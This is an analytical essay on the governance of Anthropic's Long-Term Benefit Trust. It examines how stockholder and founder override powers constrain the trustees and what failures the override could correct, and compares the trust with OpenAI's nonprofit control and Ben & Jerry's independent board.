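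The trustees also probably don't fear losing the role for its own sake. They have no financial stake to give up, serve one-year terms and tend to have senior careers elsewhere, and some have given up the role readily. Anthropic (2026) announced in January that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court and the president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, had joined the trust, but he was not among the four trustees in office that October. Two of the first trustees had also left early. Jason Matheny left in December 2023 over a possible conflict of interest, and Paul Christiano left the following April, apparently to join the US government's AI Safety Institute.

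They might still fear losing influence over later decisions. Suppose the trustees are deciding whether to support their directors in blocking a model. Let B be the benefit they expect if the block holds, L the loss they expect if an override ends the trust's influence, and p the chance that an override succeeds. Blocking the model is worthwhile if:

(1 − p) × B > p × L

This is the same as saying that p must be less than B / (B + L). The numbers below are invented.

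| Dispute | B | L | Trustees should act if the chance of an override is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| A modest improvement in testing | 10 | 30 | 25% |
| A serious risk to the public | 30 | 30 | 50% |
| A possible catastrophe | 270 | 30 | 90% |

The threat therefore restrains the trustees least when the stakes are highest, because they have little reason to save their influence for a later, less important decision. On small matters, the trustees have more to lose than to gain, but stockholders are also unlikely to start an expensive fight. The threat probably has the most effect on decisions of middling importance, which cost stockholders enough to provoke them but let the trustees tell themselves that a more important fight lies ahead, and trustees who keep reasoning this way might never act.

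The formula leaves out what the trustees could achieve even if they lost. Stockholders need time to organise a vote, so blocking a release might delay it by several weeks, and the dispute would alert regulators and the public. Both effects make defiance more attractive to the trustees.

Another forum exchange compared the trust to the US presidency. One commenter asked whether anyone would call a president powerless because Congress can override a veto or remove her from office. Another replied that a president's veto really is worthless if the opposing party has a disciplined supermajority. The threat to the trust likewise depends on whether stockholders can form a disciplined supermajority. Anthropic's outside investors have never formed a public bloc, and before the offering they probably couldn't have used the override without the founders, who are much closer to a disciplined party.

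### When the managers hold the override

If thezvi is right that the founders and employees can now override the trust together, the trustees have little reason to fear investors and more reason to fear the people whose work they are supposed to oversee. The chief executive and the president are two of the seven founders. The Straits Times described all seven as a close-knit group of executives at the core of the company's operations.

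| The trust's directors want to | If outside investors hold the override | If founders and employees hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Delay a profitable model, with the founders' support | Investors might override the trust | An override is very unlikely |
| Delay a model that the founders want to release | Investors might override the trust | The founders might override it if employees agree |
| Replace the chief executive | Investors might support the trust if they have lost confidence in him | His co-founders and the employees he manages decide |

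The last row is the hardest case for the trust. Dario and Daniela Amodei have two of the seven votes in Founder LLC. Under its ordinary majority rule, they would need only two of their five co-founders to direct the founders' share in favour of an override. The employees would then have to choose between trustees most of them have probably never met and a chief executive who can promote or dismiss them.

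This power is also closer to a settlor's right to revoke. The founders created Anthropic, which created the trust, so they would have kept part of the power to undo their own commitment. The employees' vote would be the main remaining difference, and its value depends on how independent those employees are of the founders.

Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor, considers the trust the best mechanism left for holding founders and chief executives to their stated mission. Before the offering, he worried that the founders' control might in effect exceed the trust's power on the board. thezvi expects the founders to largely run the company as long as their special share lasts. He also thinks the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body", which suggests that its members might not challenge the founders over safety even without the override.

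In a draft of its prospectus, Anthropic answers that the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". They have also pledged to give away most of their Anthropic stock. If they are as committed as the company believes, giving them the override protects the trust from investors who care only about profit. But this defence relies on the founders' good judgement, and a board chosen by outsiders is most useful when that judgement fails.

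One commenter in 2024 suggested that the trust might be meant to free Anthropic's leaders from stockholders' claims when they put safety before profit, rather than to restrain them. If so, it would make sense to let the leaders overrule it. Someone replied that Delaware law already gives directors of a public benefit corporation this freedom. The reply is persuasive about lawsuits, but stockholders of an ordinary public benefit corporation can still vote out directors they dislike, and the trust protects its directors from that.

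### What evidence would settle the question?

The best test would be a contested use of the trust's power, in which the trustees did something the people able to override them clearly opposed. Several kinds of event would help:

- If the trust elected or removed a director over the founders' objections and kept its powers, the critics' conclusion would be wrong in at least one important case.
- If stockholders rewrote the trust agreement after such a dispute, they would show that the override is more than a theoretical power.
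- If a former trustee said that fear of an override had changed a decision, that would be direct evidence for the argument from threat.
- If the trust's directors delayed a major release against the founders' wishes, that would show some independence, though the directors might have acted without any help from the trustees.

No such event appears to have become public by the time of the offering, and Fried acknowledged in June 2026 that nobody had yet tested the arrangement. The reported uses of the trust's power are ordinary appointments, beginning with Jay Kreps, the chief executive of the software company Confluent, in May 2024. Nobody reported any opposition to Kreps from stockholders or management. The trust had been due to elect a director the previous autumn, and some readers of Stein-Perlman's post suspected that Anthropic had timed the announcement to answer his criticism. He thought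 coincidence or internal pressure more likely.

The absence of a public clash is weak evidence that the override restrains the trustees, because a clash would be unlikely either way. Suppose someone initially gives a 50% probability that the override restrains them. They put the chance of no public clash in the trust's first three years at 95% if the trustees are restrained, and 80% if they are independent but usually agree with management. After three years without a clash, the probability that the override restrains the trustees rises only to about 54%.

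The trust has also had little time to use a board majority. Its appointees had outnumbered the other directors for at most seven weeks when Kreps resigned in May 2026. Kreps's seat was still vacant in October, according to loops.

Vacancies like this point to a different weakness. In a discussion of the AI Lab Watch version of Stein-Perlman's post, one commenter argued that few boards are very effective and that outsiders should assume Anthropic's trust isn't either until they see strong evidence otherwise. Another distinguished structures that are "ineffective by design" from those that are "ineffective in practice". The override could make the trust ineffective by design. The vacancies are a problem in practice, and they didn't require any stockholder to threaten the trustees. The board seat stayed empty for more than four months, and Matheny's and Christiano's places on the trust were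 unfilled in June 2024.

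## Does the override protect against trustees who fail?

The override protects well against trustees whose failures cost stockholders money, but much less against trustees who fail the public, because stockholders may not notice those failures and may even profit from them. As Anthropic and its lawyers described it in 2023, stockholders can also use the override against trustees who have done nothing wrong.

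### Anthropic's case for the override

Anthropic called the trust an experiment and said that people rarely get such a design right on the first try. It wasn't yet ready to recommend the trust to other companies. The design had already changed once. Anthropic's first investment documents, from 2021, provided for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee", and in the two years before that committee was due to elect a director, the company worked with lawyers and governance scholars to find weaknesses and improve the legal structure.

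If stockholders could easily undo the trust, they might do so as soon as it cost them money. But if nobody could change it without the trustees' consent, a mistake that gave the trustees too much power could become permanent, because they would have to agree to give up that power. Anthropic expected the trustees to agree to most changes and kept the override for the rest.

In its own account, Anthropic justified the override only by the trust's experimental nature. Morley and colleagues wrote that it is a failsafe against the trustees' actions and also "safeguards the interests of stockholders". These two purposes conflict when trustees do their job well and stockholders lose money as a result. An override meant to guard against failure should not let investors stop the trustees in that case, but one meant to protect stockholders should.

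Investors already had another protection, a board seat for Series C and later investors to fill. Anthropic created the seat when it created the trust's stock, so that the board would hear these investors' views directly.

Anthropic's later statements focus more on stability than on failing trustees. After OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman in November 2023, investors and clients asked Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same could happen at Anthropic, and he told them it could not. Dario Amodei told Time that Anthropic's "checks and balances" made it much harder for such a crisis to occur. According to The Standard, the prospectus's aim of "long-term flexibility" concerns the possible end of the Class T stock, so it is at most indirect evidence of why Anthropic would keep an override.

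The prospectus also offers public investors little of the protection that the lawyers described. Anthropic warned them that the interests of the trust and the founders may differ from theirs, and that its structure could make directors harder to remove by stockholder vote, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC*. Anthropic also warned that its decisions may conflict with its financial interests, even in the long term, The Straits Times reported.

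### Why the required supermajority rises

Anthropic gave two reasons for making the override harder to use over time: it would need fewer corrections as it gained experience, and the stakes would grow. The lawyers added that a more powerful technology needs a firmer commitment. If the override uses the certificate's thresholds, the required supermajority rose in November 2025.

Growing experience does not explain that timing well, because the threshold rose about five months before Anthropic announced that the trust's appointees held a board majority. A rule tied to experience could have counted from the day they first held that majority.

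Higher stakes could also justify a lower threshold, since bad trustees can do more harm when the company's models are more powerful. Raising the threshold makes sense only if wrongly removing good trustees becomes more harmful than failing to remove bad ones. That is plausible for Anthropic, because bad trustees can act only by choosing directors, which takes time, and those directors have legal duties to stockholders. But if stockholders wrongly remove good trustees, the company loses its main internal check from people without a financial stake.

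Ending the trust now seems to depend more on who agrees than on a percentage. According to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), dissolving the trust requires the approval of all seven co-founders and a majority vote of the stockholders with voting rights. If this means a majority of the general vote, the second condition adds almost nothing, because the seven founders together already have about 61% of that vote. If it means a majority of Class A stock alone, the founders have about 22% and need the support of roughly 36% of the remaining Class A stock.

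This rule is stricter than thezvi's reading, in which four founders might be enough if the employees agree. But the rule may cover only dissolution. Roberto Tallarita, a Harvard law professor, told NPR that founders and employees could ally in a safety dispute and "neutralize" the trustees' control rights. His description fits a separate power to change the trust without ending it. If both accounts are right, one founder could block the trust's dissolution but not the loss of its powers.

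### Which failures would stockholders notice and correct?

**Incapacity** is the easiest failure to correct. If one trustee falls ill, the others can choose a replacement when the one-year term ends. The override matters if most of the trustees die, resign or become unable to serve, because there might then be nobody able to elect successors or consent to new rules. Stockholders would notice the vacancies and have no financial reason to leave them unfilled. They could still miss an 85% threshold if many holders didn't vote, so even an unopposed fix might have to go through a court.

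**Deadlock** is harder to see from outside. The trust holds a single Class T share, so its trustees must agree on how to vote it. With one of the five places empty, as in October 2026, they could split two to two. Stockholders would notice if a board seat stayed vacant, but they couldn't tell whether the trustees were deadlocked or just slow to find a candidate. Stockholders could use the override to add a tie-breaking rule. Deadlock is one of the better arguments for letting them act without the trustees' consent, because deadlocked trustees might not be able to agree on a fix either.

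**Capture** means trustees serve an outside interest, such as a competitor, a government or a political movement. Stockholders would want to stop trustees who helped a competitor, if they found out, but would have less reason to act against trustees who had grown too close to investors. The founders would have little reason to act against trustees who deferred to them, and no one could dissolve the trust without the founders' approval.

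People may also disagree about what counts as capture. TheWrap noted in 2023 that at least two of the five trustees had connections to effective altruism, a movement with ties to some of the OpenAI directors who had removed Altman. One investor might see such connections as outside influence and another as the AI safety expertise the trust was supposed to have.

**Misuse of power** could include choosing directors in return for favours or repeatedly dismissing them out of spite. Stockholders would see unusual board changes but not a secret payment. The trustees' limited powers already reduce the damage they could do, and a lawsuit to enforce the trust can address breaches of its rules. The override adds a remedy for harmful conduct that is within the rules.

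**Drift** is the hardest failure to detect. The trustees choose their own successors, and by October 2026 only Neil Buddy Shah remained of the five Anthropic's board had picked. Each new trustee might differ only slightly from the last, so stockholders may never see a single event that prompts them to call a vote. Discussing OpenAI's structure, Jesse Fried told Gioino that a governance arrangement has to work with future members "who are not as congenial" as the present ones.

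Stockholders would probably notice if trustees became too cautious, but not if they became too lenient. If the trustees' directors rejected safe and profitable products, revenue would suffer and investors would complain. Leniency might raise revenue, and nobody with a vote would have a financial reason to object. HeadTopics points out that public benefit is much harder to measure than profit, which makes leniency harder to prove. The public also knows little about how the trustees work. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article in the Swiss business magazine Bilanz, called the trust opaque.

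### An override that needs no finding of failure

Neither 2023 account says that anyone must show the trustees have failed before stockholders can use the override. A supermajority could use the same procedure to remove a trustee for taking bribes or for supporting an expensive safety test.

The second case is realistic because testing takes time. Israel told Time that a company gains a clear economic advantage from having the best model on the market for longer, while its researchers grow more confident in a model's safety the longer they test it. A trustee who supports directors who take that time may be doing the job correctly while costing stockholders a lot of money.

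The delay of Anthropic's Claude Mythos model shows how much can depend on the founders' view. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos in April 2026 because it could find and exploit software vulnerabilities, and released a related model with safeguards for general use on 9 June. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told NPR that agreement between the trust and the founders had helped the company delay Mythos when they felt they were "leading the pack". He did not describe what the trustees did, so this is weak evidence of their influence. But if the founders had wanted to release Mythos and the trust's directors had refused, their caution could have become a reason for an override.

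When Anthropic announced Ben Bernanke's appointment, it described the trust as "a check on how Anthropic develops and deploys AI". If the founders and employees can together change the trust, they can remove the check on their own work without having to say what the trustees did wrong.

A defender of the override could answer that a requirement to show cause would lead to lawsuits. The trustees must balance profit, the company's mission and the interests of the people it affects, so almost any decision could be called either a failure or a reasonable judgement. Israel said the company's legal form gives its board "a flexibility, not a mandate", and the trust's purpose involves the same kind of balancing. Trustees who lost a vote would argue in court that no cause existed, and until the judge ruled, nobody would know for certain who could choose most of Anthropic's directors.

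A cause requirement would also not cover mistakes in the trust's design, which were Anthropic's original worry and which it said it wanted to be able to correct. If the design is wrong, honest and competent trustees might produce bad results without failing at anything, and stockholders would then have no cause to act.

On this view, a very high threshold serves the same purpose as a cause requirement, because stockholders with different interests will rarely agree unless something has gone badly wrong. A hypothetical with invented numbers shows what this assumes. Stockholders attempt an override in 100 disputes. The trustees are failing in 20 and doing their job at stockholders' expense in the other 80.

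| Result | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides of failing trustees, out of 20 | 14 | 8 |
| Overrides of trustees doing their job, out of 80 | 24 | 4 |
| Share of all overrides that are justified | 37% | 67% |
| Failing trustees who stay in office | 6 | 12 |

The higher threshold makes each override more likely to be justified, but it leaves twice as many failing trustees in place. The first effect depends on stockholders uniting more readily against failing trustees than against trustees who only cost them money. If stockholders care only about the money they lose, a higher threshold blocks justified and unjustified overrides equally. Only 20% of successful overrides would then be justified, the same as the share of disputes in which the trustees were failing.

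Proof of bribery would probably unite founders, employees and investors against the trustees, while a delay for safety would divide them, since some employees joined Anthropic because they share the trustees' concerns. The override therefore seems likely to be easier to use in the first case, but how much easier now depends mostly on the founders. One founder's refusal could protect a trust that is doing its job, as defenders of the high threshold hope, but it could also protect a failing one.

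### Other safeguards and their costs

Anthropic could let only a court remove trustees, and only for cause. Judges are good at deciding whether someone took a bribe or can no longer serve, but they are poorly placed to decide whether a model needed two more months of testing, and would probably defer to the trustees on that. Court removal would therefore protect good trustees, but it would do little about drift and nothing about flaws in the Trust's design. The rule would also have to stop stockholders from amending the trustees' powers without cause, or stockholders could leave the trustees in office but take away their powers.

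An independent trust protector could judge more than legal breaches. Stockholders might propose an override, and the protector might then confirm that the trustees had failed or that the design needed repair. This would prevent an override based only on lost profit. But someone has to choose the protector, who could be captured or drift just as the trustees could. A protector chosen by the founders would add little independence, and one chosen by the trustees would be judging the people who appointed them.

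Limiting the vote to disinterested holders would exclude people with a personal stake in the dispute. In a conflict between the trustees and the founders, this would remove the Class F share and the founders' 22% of Class A stock. An override would then need 75% of the remaining Class A stock, or about 58.5% of the whole class. The founders could no longer override the trust, but the remaining investors would still gain from a profitable release. Almost every stockholder has a financial interest in such a release, though employees who have pledged most of their shares to charity may have the least.

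The forum commenter's square-root rule would give more influence to small holders, such as employees and former employees. Suppose one fund owns a million shares and 10,000 people own 100 each. Under the usual rule, each side has half the votes. Under the square-root rule, the fund has 1,000 votes and the small holders have 100,000, or about 99% of the total. But if the fund secretly divided its stake among 100 companies, each with 10,000 shares, it would have 10,000 votes instead of 1,000.

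The commenter's remedy was to take votes away from shares that change hands. This no longer suits Anthropic now that it is public, because ordinary trading would remove votes from most Class A stock over time. Many small holders are also now public investors with no connection to the company, who may know little about the trustees and often don't vote.

A waiting period with public notice would be the easiest of these safeguards to add. Stockholders might have to publish a proposed override, with their reasons, 60 days before it took effect. The trustees could reply in public, and employees, regulators and customers could respond before the change became final. US securities rules would probably make Anthropic disclose such an important change anyway, but perhaps only after it had happened.

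The delay would be dangerous if the trustees were acting badly, because they could spend the 60 days replacing directors. Anthropic could freeze the trust's power to change the board during that time, but stockholders might then announce an override they couldn't win to stop the trustees from acting. Allowing only one freeze per year would reduce that problem. A determined supermajority could still override the trust after giving notice, but its members would have to explain publicly what the trustees had done wrong, a requirement that appears in neither 2023 account.

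## What happened at other companies with a body meant to protect a mission?

At OpenAI and the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, investors prevailed over the body meant to protect the mission, though they had no lawful power to overrule it. This took five days at OpenAI in 2023 and more than four years at Ben & Jerry's. But in 2025 state regulators used their legal powers to stop OpenAI from ending its nonprofit's control. These cases suggest that in an open crisis a formal override matters less than control of money and staff, but that it matters more in quieter disputes.

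| Body | What it controlled | Who could lawfully remove its members |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's nonprofit board in 2023 | The whole for-profit business | Only the board itself |
| OpenAI Foundation since October 2025 | Every appointment to the company's board, and a veto on safety matters | Only its own directors, whom state attorneys general supervise |
| Ben & Jerry's independent board from 2000 | The company's social mission and brand | Only a majority of its nine independent directors |
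| Anthropic's trust under the 2023 terms | A majority of the company's board | A supermajority of stockholders, by amending the trust agreement |

*AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) has the fullest comparison. Fried and Reiter call people "guardians" if they choose their own successors and can put a mission ahead of investors' profits. As far as they could tell, only Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic have ever combined investors with guardians whose mission conflicted sharply with profit from the start. Fried disclosed that he had been an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper.

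### OpenAI in November 2023

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 its directors moved the business into a for-profit subsidiary to raise money. Microsoft became the main outside investor, but the nonprofit's directors kept full control and apparently owed investors no duty to make a profit. OpenAI advised investors to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation".

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, and said he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Worries about safety seem to have contributed to the decision, and personal conflicts may have too. Microsoft found out only minutes in advance. An executive protested that the board could not have a duty to let the company die, and one director replied that destroying it could be consistent with the mission.

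Two days later the board appointed a new interim chief executive, and Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman and his colleagues. About 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees then threatened to move to Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman returned. On 22 November the board agreed to Altman's return. Only one of the directors who had dismissed him stayed, and Microsoft gained the right to send an observer to board meetings.

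The employees defeated the directors without anyone using a legal power to overrule them. They could do this because the company would have been worth very little without its staff, and Microsoft's offer made their threat to leave credible. Many employees also had money at stake, since they held equity in a company worth more than $80 billion, as Time reported.

Anthropic's trust would face the same danger with or without an override, because the directors it elects could not stop employees from following a dismissed chief executive to a competitor. An override might not have ended OpenAI's crisis sooner, since gathering a supermajority could easily take longer than the five days the crisis lasted. It might have deterred OpenAI's directors from acting at all, although people prepared to see the company destroyed may not have worried much about losing their seats.

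Fried and Reiter think the dismissal may have made OpenAI less safe. Altman ended up staying, while Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati, two executives with a reputation for caution, later left to start competing companies. Time quotes Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who voted to dismiss Altman, as arguing that companies' self-regulation will be unenforceable under the pressure of "immense profit incentives", so governments must take an active part. In their view, better rules for removing guardians would not solve the problem.

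### OpenAI since October 2025

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to make its nonprofit a large stockholder without control. The change needed approval from the attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has major operations. After discussions with both offices, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would keep control. In October the attorneys general agreed, with conditions, not to oppose the final structure.

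The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26% of the for-profit company, which has become a public benefit corporation like Anthropic. The foundation has much more power than Anthropic's trust:

- It appoints all the company's directors and can remove any of them.
- It can veto changes to the company's public benefit and certain major transactions.
- Its Safety and Security Committee can stop the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own risk thresholds.

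On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests, while Anthropic's directors may consider both on any issue.

Holders of two thirds of the shares that the foundation does not own can remove up to a third of the board in any 12 months, but the foundation chooses the replacements. Microsoft owns 27% of the company, or about 36% of those shares. If each share carries one vote, the other holders can't reach two thirds without Microsoft.

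The attorneys general can intervene if OpenAI breaks the conditions, for instance if the foundation keeps directors who act against the mission. OpenAI would presumably also need their agreement to loosen the conditions. Fried told Gioino he would not be surprised if the company asked for changes because its structure made a public offering difficult. Fried and Reiter doubt that the attorneys general have the will, resources or political influence to protect the public effectively.

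Still, the 2025 agreement is the best evidence among these cases that formal power matters. OpenAI planned to end the nonprofit's control, and it changed that plan because public officials could lawfully refuse it. Anthropic's trust is not a charity, and no attorney general appears to have a similar say over changes to its terms.

The agreement protects the foundation's powers, but it can't make the foundation use them. All but one of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board when the new structure began, and Gioino reports that Altman had selected the board. Fried and Reiter's paper describes no case in which the safety committee used its veto. The arrangement has therefore shown that a regulator can preserve guardians' powers, but it hasn't yet shown that guardians will use those powers to resist the company's managers.

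### Ben & Jerry's independent board

When Unilever, a consumer goods company, bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to give an independent board "primary responsibility" for the social mission and the brand. Nine of the 11 directors chose their own successors, and Unilever chose the other two. The board could stop the chief executive from using the trademark in ways it reasonably considered inconsistent with the brand. Unilever appointed the chief executive and controlled finances and operations.

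For two decades the two sides kept their disputes private. In 2008, according to the board, Unilever dropped a plan to close a factory in Vermont after the board objected. A stockholder override would probably have changed that dispute, because Unilever owned every share and could have met any supermajority requirement alone and replaced the directors.

The arrangement broke down in July 2021, when Ben & Jerry's announced it would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract because it did not want its ice cream sold in the occupied Palestinian territories. The board had decided this against Unilever's wishes. Several US states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities, and the licensee sued.

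Fried and Reiter write that Unilever lost almost $10 billion of market value very quickly. They acknowledge that the company had also just published disappointing results, and according to the news headline they cite for the fall, the cause was rising commodity prices. The boycott announcement clearly hurt Unilever, but the $10 billion figure is a poor measure of how much.

In June 2022 Unilever settled with the licensee by giving him the rights to sell the ice cream indefinitely in Israel and the territories under its Hebrew and Arabic names. The board's actions had led to the opposite of what it wanted, and it sued Unilever, winning some concessions in a settlement that December. Unilever agreed to pay $5 million over two years to human rights and humanitarian groups chosen by the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, subject to Unilever's reasonable consent. Unilever later promised $2 million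 a year for Palestinian almond farmers for at least ten years. The board sued again in 2024, alleging that Unilever had broken these promises and blocked the board's public statements. Unilever denied the allegations.

Unilever moved its ice cream business into a separate company, The Magnum Ice Cream Company, in December 2025. Magnum then changed Ben & Jerry's bylaws to limit independent directors to nine years and counted the years they had already served, which disqualified Mittal and two others. It also required directors to sign its code of conduct, and the remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign, leaving only the two company appointees on the board.

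Magnum had found a way to empty the board without an agreed right to remove its members. This resembles the "end runs" that Anthropic said it wanted to prevent when it applied the same amendment process to all its main documents. CFO Brew's *Magnum Ice Cream trims Ben and Jerry’s board* (2026) reports that Magnum accused Mittal of serious misconduct, while co-founder Ben Cohen accused Magnum of dismantling the board. Marrow's *Ben & Jerry’s Foundation joins lawsuit challenging The Magnum Ice Cream Company* quotes Magnum's statement that the changes were "wholly aligned with the merger agreement". The Ben & Jerry's Foundation, a charity funded by the ice cream company, had joined the lawsuit after Magnum stopped paying it.

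Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026) reported that a federal judge dismissed major parts of the case against Unilever in August 2026. The judge rejected seven of the ten claims and part of an eighth, according to RetailDetail's *Un juge rejette la plupart des plaintes déposées par Ben & Jerry’s*. The two claims that survived intact concern overdue payments to Ben & Jerry's and to almond farmers, not the board's independence.

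The case continues with Magnum as the defendant, so the court may still have to decide whether the bylaw changes were lawful. In January, Magnum said it would appoint a new independent chair, who would then choose other directors. Cohen wants to buy Ben & Jerry's back, but Magnum has repeatedly ruled out a sale. In *Ben & Jerry’s legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga* (Wells-Spackman, 2026), he described the dispute as a question of whether the company will keep taking stands "that not everybody agrees with".

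Fried and Reiter blame the directors. They argue that the boycott fell outside the company's historical mission, which covered matters such as sustainable farming and charity, and that the company's articles required the mission to be nonpartisan. *Social Mission Impossible* (2024), a law review article, argues that the danger is an unchecked parent company whose motives differ from its subsidiary's. Events after 2021 support both views. The directors chose a fight they could not win, and Unilever and Magnum could work around a board that controlled neither the money nor the staff.

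Anthropic's trust is in a stronger position in this respect, because it elects most of the directors who oversee the chief executive.

### The case for a "kill switch"

Critics usually argue that guardians will do too little, because they gain nothing personally from pursuing the mission and the company always needs investors' money. Fried and Reiter add that guardians may do too much, harming investors and also defeating their own mission. They call this danger "Ben & Jerry's risk".

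They think Anthropic's design carries less of this risk than OpenAI's, mainly because of the override, which they call a "kill switch". They also give two smaller reasons, that the trustees are allowed to consider profit and that they elect only part of the board.

The two scholars don't expect investors to use the switch when humanity is truly in danger. They argue that most investors would not oppose caution in that case, and that any who did might fear public criticism or government intervention. They think investors would be more likely to use it against trustees whom outsiders also considered unreasonable. But a real dispute would probably be about whether the danger exists, and investors who sincerely believed a model was safe could remove trustees who correctly thought it was not.

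Fried and Reiter use the chocolate maker Hershey and the drug company Novo Nordisk to show that self-selected controllers do not always cause trouble. A trust that supports a school controls Hershey, and a foundation that funds research and humanitarian work controls Novo Nordisk. Both controllers need their company's profits to do this work, so they rarely have reason to oppose the company's investors. This supports the view that a conflict between mission and profit causes the trouble, rather than self-selection alone.

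There is much less direct evidence for the kill switch. The paper is dated less than three weeks after Anthropic announced that the trust's appointees made up a majority of the board. Fried and Reiter admit that they don't know why Anthropic has avoided a public crisis, and suggest its youth and its particular leaders as possible reasons. They are still confident that the kill switch makes such a crisis much less likely.

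The paper also questions whether the switch benefits the public, because it weakens trustees' ability to pursue the mission and makes them more likely to do too little. Even strong guardians at one or two companies might achieve little, because competitors could take up the profitable projects they rejected. The paper leaves open whether society is better off with fully protected guardians at OpenAI, so its preference for Anthropic's design is based mostly on the risk to investors and the chance that guardians' efforts will backfire.

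No direct reply to the paper seems to have appeared by November 2026. Roberto Tallarita, whom Fried and Reiter thank for comments, had made the usual criticism in 2023, writing that even creative governance structures would struggle to "tame the profit motive". He returned to the subject in a podcast, *Anthropic’s Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure* (Frazier 2026), which covers Anthropic's new share classes and what could make a commitment to safety last when it conflicts with profit.

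Those share classes weaken part of Fried and Reiter's case. In May 2026, they expected new funding or a public offering to dilute the founders and make it harder for them to block the kill switch. The founders' special share has prevented that, and on thezvi's reading, outside investors can no longer use the switch to protect themselves. Their paper does not consider how a kill switch would work if it were controlled by the managers the trust is supposed to check.
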